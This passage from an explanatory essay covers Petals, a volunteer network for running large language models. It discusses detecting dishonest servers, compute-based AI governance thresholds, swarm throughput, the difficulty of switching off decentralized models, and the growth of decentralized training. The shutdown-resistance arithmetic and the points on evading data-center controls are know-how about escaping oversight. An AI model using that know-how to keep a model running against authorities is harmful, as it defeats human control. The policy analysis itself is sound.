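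*PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for running language models that hides a prompt's sender from the server. This helps users who want to keep their identity secret, but less so if the text of the prompt reveals who they are.

### Wrong outputs and how to catch them

A server can also return wrong results, because of a fault or on purpose. Petals can replace a server that disconnects, but it doesn't notice one that stays online and sends bad numbers. Later blocks then work with these numbers, and the reply may still look normal. Long chains make this more likely. Suppose that 1% of servers are dishonest and a client picks its servers at random. A chain of three then has about a 3% chance of including a dishonest one, and a chain of 22 has a chance of

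1 − 0.99^22 = 20%.

Volunteers have little to gain from cheating, unless they want to manipulate other people's results. Reward points would have given them another reason to cheat, because they could have earned them by sending back made-up numbers instead of doing the computation.

In the 2022 paper, Borzunov and colleagues proposed that servers deposit some of their points as a pledge. For each request, a server would also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its input and output, so that it could not later deny what it had sent. Anyone who caught an error could claim the pledge once a trusted third party had confirmed the error. However, different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, and even the smallest difference changes the hash completely. The third party would therefore have to compare the numbers themselves and decide whether a difference came from rounding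 or cheating.

The 2023 paper instead proposed validators, which would send test requests to servers and ban those that answered wrongly. The tests would have to look like normal requests, or a dishonest server could answer correctly only when tested. Even then, occasional cheating is hard to catch. If a server falsifies 1% of its answers, 100 tests have a 63% chance of catching it, and about 300 tests are needed for a 95% chance. By then, the server may have given wrong answers to many users.

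Clients could also run the same request through two chains with no servers in common and compare the results. This can catch an error before the user relies on the answer, but it takes twice the computing power. If the results differ, the client needs a third chain to tell which is wrong. If the same person runs servers in both chains, that person can make both return the same false result.

The release notes announce neither pledges nor validators. Since version 2.1, clients have been able to block particular servers, but users first have to find out which ones to block.

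Later methods deal better with the rounding problem. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the computer that runs the model save a short record of the largest values in its final activations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same model runs the finished text through it and compares the values, allowing for small differences. This is much faster than generating the text again, because the checker can process all the tokens at once. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

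A Petals client couldn't run this check, because it doesn't have the model's blocks. A validator with the whole model could, but the record covers only the end of the chain, so the validator could tell that something had gone wrong but not which server was responsible. Finding that server would take a similar record from every server, and a trusted computer with the same blocks to check them. TOPLOC also doesn't help with privacy, since the checker needs to see the text.

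People who host servers face fewer risks. According to the project, hosting does not let others run their own code on the host's computer, because clients send it numbers instead of programs. A host still has to trust the Petals software and the model files. Older PyTorch model files can contain code that runs when someone loads them. Petals 2.1 added support for safetensors, a format that avoids this danger by storing only data.

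## What Petals implies for governing AI through computing power

Many proposals for overseeing AI focus on the chips and data centers it needs, an approach called compute governance. Petals seems to undermine this approach because it lets people run large models on graphics cards they already own.

### What compute-based rules cover

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, summarizes a 2024 report by Girish Sastry and 18 co-authors on why computing power, or compute, is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Compute is detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical goods that a government can keep from particular buyers. It is quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated in a few companies that design chips, make them or build the machines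 for making them.

Governments can use compute to see who is developing AI, to direct chips to some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules. Heim and colleagues warn that such powers could also invade privacy and entrench authoritarian governments. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, so the rules would intentionally exclude most people who own one or two gaming graphics cards.

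Current rules mostly depend on how many operations were used to train a model. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), the EU AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 combines a threshold of 10^26 with one for the developer's revenue. An executive order by President Biden also used 10^26, but the government has since rescinded it.

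A common estimate for the number of training operations is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

For Llama 2 (70B), which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10^23 operations, about a twelfth of the EU threshold. BLOOM is also well below it. Even if the 384 GPUs that trained it had run at their full speed of 312 trillion operations per second for all three and a half months, the total would have been about 1.1 × 10^24. Llama 3.1 (405B) is above the EU threshold, but there is no evidence that volunteers ever served it through Petals.

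### What Petals adds to a published model

Petals adapts models with published weights to particular tasks and serves them to users, but it does not train new models. Serving a finished model adds nothing to its training compute, so thresholds based on training compute would not apply to a swarm's work, even if the swarm were very large. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues more broadly that compute governance as currently practiced "is a governance of training".

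In December 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in issue 354 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that most AI policy assumed companies would train large models on supercomputers and serve them from big, tightly connected clusters. He wrote that the assumption about serving "could be false", because Petals could let ad hoc groups run the models on mixed hardware over ordinary internet connections. Since Petals also supports fine-tuning, Clark expected adaptation to become more decentralized and therefore hard to control.

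Borzunov and colleagues, whose paper Clark was discussing, took the opposite view. They did not expect Petals to have any direct negative impacts, since people could already use the same models through "APIs, offloading, or other means".

This reply is weak on APIs, because a company that runs a model on its own machines can check who its customers are, refuse harmful requests and close accounts, while Petals has no operator who can do this. But offloading also avoids these controls, and it needs only one computer.

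Most of the loss of control happens when a developer publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can then remove safeguards, fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and pass on copies that nobody can recall. It gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. The Petals package had about 500 downloads a month in late 2025, which suggests that Petals was a minor route to open-weight models.

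Clark was right that adaptation is hard to control through compute, but this is true even without Petals. The 17-hour example of fine-tuning BLOOM processes about 4.1 million tokens. By the formula above, that takes around 4 × 10^18 operations, less than one two-millionth of the EU threshold. Anyone who could rent three A100s could do it without a swarm, and smaller models can be fine-tuned on a single gaming card.

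Petals therefore most helps people who want to run a large published model interactively but have only one small GPU. How much this matters for policy depends on how much text a swarm can produce.

### A million tokens at six tokens per second

At Petals' advertised top speed for Llama 2, 6 tokens per second, one stream of text takes

1,000,000 / 6 = 166,667 seconds

to reach a million tokens, or about 46 hours. The same calculation for other setups gives:

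| Setup | Tokens per second | Time for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM on 14 volunteer servers | 0.83 | 14 days |
| BLOOM on ten RTX 3090s, one user | 1.65 | 7 days |
| Llama 2 at Petals' advertised top speed | 6 | 46 hours |
| BLOOM on ten RTX 3090s, ten users in total | 11.7 | 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 on one large machine, without Petals | 21.5 | 13 hours |

A person chatting with the model may not mind these speeds, but an agent (a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps) can easily need far more text. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each of 50 actions. At 6 tokens per second, the writing alone would take 4.6 hours. Adding servers to the swarm doesn't help much, because the agent usually has to see the result of one step before it can start the next.

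Agents also process a lot of input, which is faster than generating text because a model can process all the tokens of an input together. The 14 volunteer servers processed a single 128-token text at 32.6 tokens per second, about 39 times as fast as they generated text. With 64 such texts at once, they processed 179 tokens per second.

The speed of one stream also understates how useful a swarm is, because a swarm can run several streams in parallel. In tests by Borzunov and colleagues on the fast network, ten users sharing ten RTX 3090s together generated seven times as much text as one user alone, who left most of the cards idle most of the time. With delays of 100 milliseconds, the ten users together got only 3.4 tokens per second.

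Someone running many independent tasks could use a swarm this way, but would need a lot of hardware. A thousand agents that each write a million tokens a day need about 11,600 tokens per second. At the rate of the ten RTX 3090s on the fast network, that would take roughly 10,000 cards. Processing more texts at once on each card would reduce the number of cards needed, as long as they had enough memory for the attention caches. A company with a data center could do this work much more easily.

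Inference scaling now also lets models improve their answers by using more compute while they run, for example by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much compute on a task can improve results as much as using three to ten times as much in pre-training, though the gains often level off. In one of Ord's examples, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much compute on a task. The model trained with 10^24 operations would be below both the EU and California thresholds.

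A swarm is poorly suited to the largest increases in tokens per answer. If a normal answer has 1,000 tokens, one 10,000 times as long has 10 million, which takes 19 days at 6 tokens per second. Independent attempts can run in parallel, so 100 streams at that speed would generate the same total in under five hours, but a single long chain of reasoning can't be split up this way.

According to Ord, inference scaling has two opposite effects on open-weight models. The weights are worth less to people who can't afford the compute to use them well. But this compute doesn't have to be in one giant data center, so customer checks, data-center monitoring and export controls may do less to limit who gets capable AI. Ord also notes that someone who needs only a few very good answers, for example about biological weapons, might be willing to pay for them. Smaller data centers seem more likely than volunteers'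 homes to benefit from this shift, because they avoid the network delay that Petals adds to every token.

### Switching off a swarm

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself spread its capabilities on a large scale, because running the model for many users still takes expensive chips, usually in data centers. Governments could intervene at those data centers if a model turned out to be dangerous. A network like Petals, in which participants run the model for each other without a central operator, might remove this option.

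*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes the same difficulty. A company can cut the power to its servers, but a decentralized model keeps running as long as the remaining participants together hold all of it.

Petals' design shows how this could work. Imagine a model divided into 22 stretches of blocks, with three servers for each stretch and 66 servers in total. If each server has a 50% chance of being shut down, the chance that every stretch keeps at least one server is

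(1 − 0.5^3)^22 = 5%.

The swarm would almost certainly stop at first. But about 33 servers would remain, enough for a complete copy of the model, and Petals servers move to other blocks when they find a gap. To stop the swarm permanently, at least 45 of the 66 servers would have to leave.

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, distinguish two problems for the law. There may be nobody to hold responsible, or the responsible person may be unable to stop the system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison.

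The Petals developers couldn't have switched off strangers' computers either, but the public swarm was much easier to disrupt than Ethereum. It depended on a fixed list of addresses, and investigators could have looked up its servers in the shared directory as easily as clients did. It also relied on unpaid volunteers, while Ethereum pays the people who keep it running.

Payment is also important in Long's proposal. Long works at Pluralis Research, a company that builds networks for decentralized training, and wants contributors to own shares in the model they train. Long admits that this makes the off-switch problem worse, because people would have to give up income to shut the model down, and calls it the most significant long-term risk of the approach.

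Long nevertheless argues that decentralization would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. Companies would have less reason to race each other if the largest models came from shared projects. Everyone could see the training data and methods, which would make it harder to hide harmful behavior in a model. And if no participant could extract the complete weights, nobody could secretly fine-tune the model for harmful purposes.

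The last argument doesn't apply to Petals, which serves models that anyone can download. For Long's system, it depends on keeping the weights inside the network, and Long leaves the technical details of that to later work. Public training data would help outsiders look for problems, but they might not find them. It is also unclear why companies would stop racing when, as Long notes, they could use their own large clusters to earn shares in a decentralized model.

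Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralizing AI is good overall. They agree that it could keep power from concentrating in a few companies or countries. It might also let people contribute private data, such as recordings from their cars, without handing it over to an AI developer.

### How far decentralized training has come

Decentralized training would be a bigger problem for compute governance than Petals, because it could create new models outside large data centers. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in December 2025, found that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as Grok 4. But the compute used in the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with a recent rate of about fivefold for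 the largest models.

If both rates continued, decentralized training would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years, around mid-2031.

Slow connections are a serious obstacle, but Epoch AI expects developers to overcome it. With the simplest method, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take about 5,000 years. With newer methods, each participant trains alone for up to 500 steps before sharing results, and compresses what it sends. These methods lose some efficiency. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly projects that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a central cluster.

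The harder part is finding enough computers. Epoch AI used two earlier projects to estimate how many people might contribute. Folding@home, the volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, a run of 100 days would use

2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 million seconds = 2.1 × 10^25 operations,

about as much as GPT-4 and twice the EU threshold. Long puts the peak at only 1.2 × 10^18, which would bring the same run down to roughly the threshold. Both are generous estimates for training, because Folding@home's computers didn't have to exchange results all the time.

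Epoch AI's other comparison is Bitcoin, whose network contains about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money could pay for a one-gigawatt data center, enough to train a model using 3 × 10^27 operations. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models, but they show how much hardware people will buy when they expect to profit. Based on the two comparisons, Epoch AI thinks decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, which would let their current growth continue for another three to six years.

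Two runs published in 2026 show how the field has developed since:

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with suitable hardware |
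| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone with suitable hardware |

In April 2025, Clark predicted in *Import AI 409* that a run with 70 to 100 billion parameters would appear by December. Covenant-72B was in training by then. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 (70B), which Meta released in 2023. Covenant-72B scored higher than Llama 2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%).

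Covenant-72B used about 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience, far short of a 20-fold increase. Its total was a twentieth of the EU threshold. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-center GPUs, so these weren't typical home users. On average, 17 participants contributed at a time.

Pluralis-8B was much smaller but closer to the idea behind Petals. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split the model into seven parts, and no participant held all of them. They trained it for 40 days on 330 computers, most of them with consumer graphics cards. The run was 63% as efficient as training on data-center GPUs in one place.

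Both runs still had points where someone could have intervened. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their results through storage provided by the internet company Cloudflare. In the Pluralis run, a central program controlled which computers could join, and Pluralis hosted the services that saved the model's progress.

Large companies also train single models across several data centers, but for regulators this differs from pooling volunteers' computers. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about training across data centers overstated, because only around a dozen companies own enough of them to train the most advanced models. According to the article, reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback, could make oversight harder because the computers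 don't need to communicate as often.

Reinforcement learning also makes the line between serving and training less clear, because the model has to generate many attempts during training. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run that trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way, the computers generating text used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if decentralized training keeps growing. It also cites a more fundamental objection from a critic named Mueller, who considers AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. This objection is stronger against rules for every computer that can run a model than against rules for the few data centers that can train the most advanced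 models.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful for a similar reason. Better methods let people train over slower connections, but they don't reduce the compute needed, and large companies can adopt them too. However, export controls can't do much about Petals, because it runs on gaming cards that people already own.

### The gap between open and closed models

For now, people who want a capable model outside any company's control are much better off downloading one than training one together. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay, puts the gap at about six months and says it has stayed close to that for several years. It also points out that people who download a model can use it but usually lack the compute to develop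 it much further.

Open-weight models depend on companies willing to pay for training and give away the result. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter in 2026 supporting open weights. If companies stopped publishing their models anyway, Kryś and colleagues think decentralized training could become a more important source of open-weight models. Petals could help people run models trained this way, but only if those who trained them published the weights, which Pluralis hopes to make impossible.
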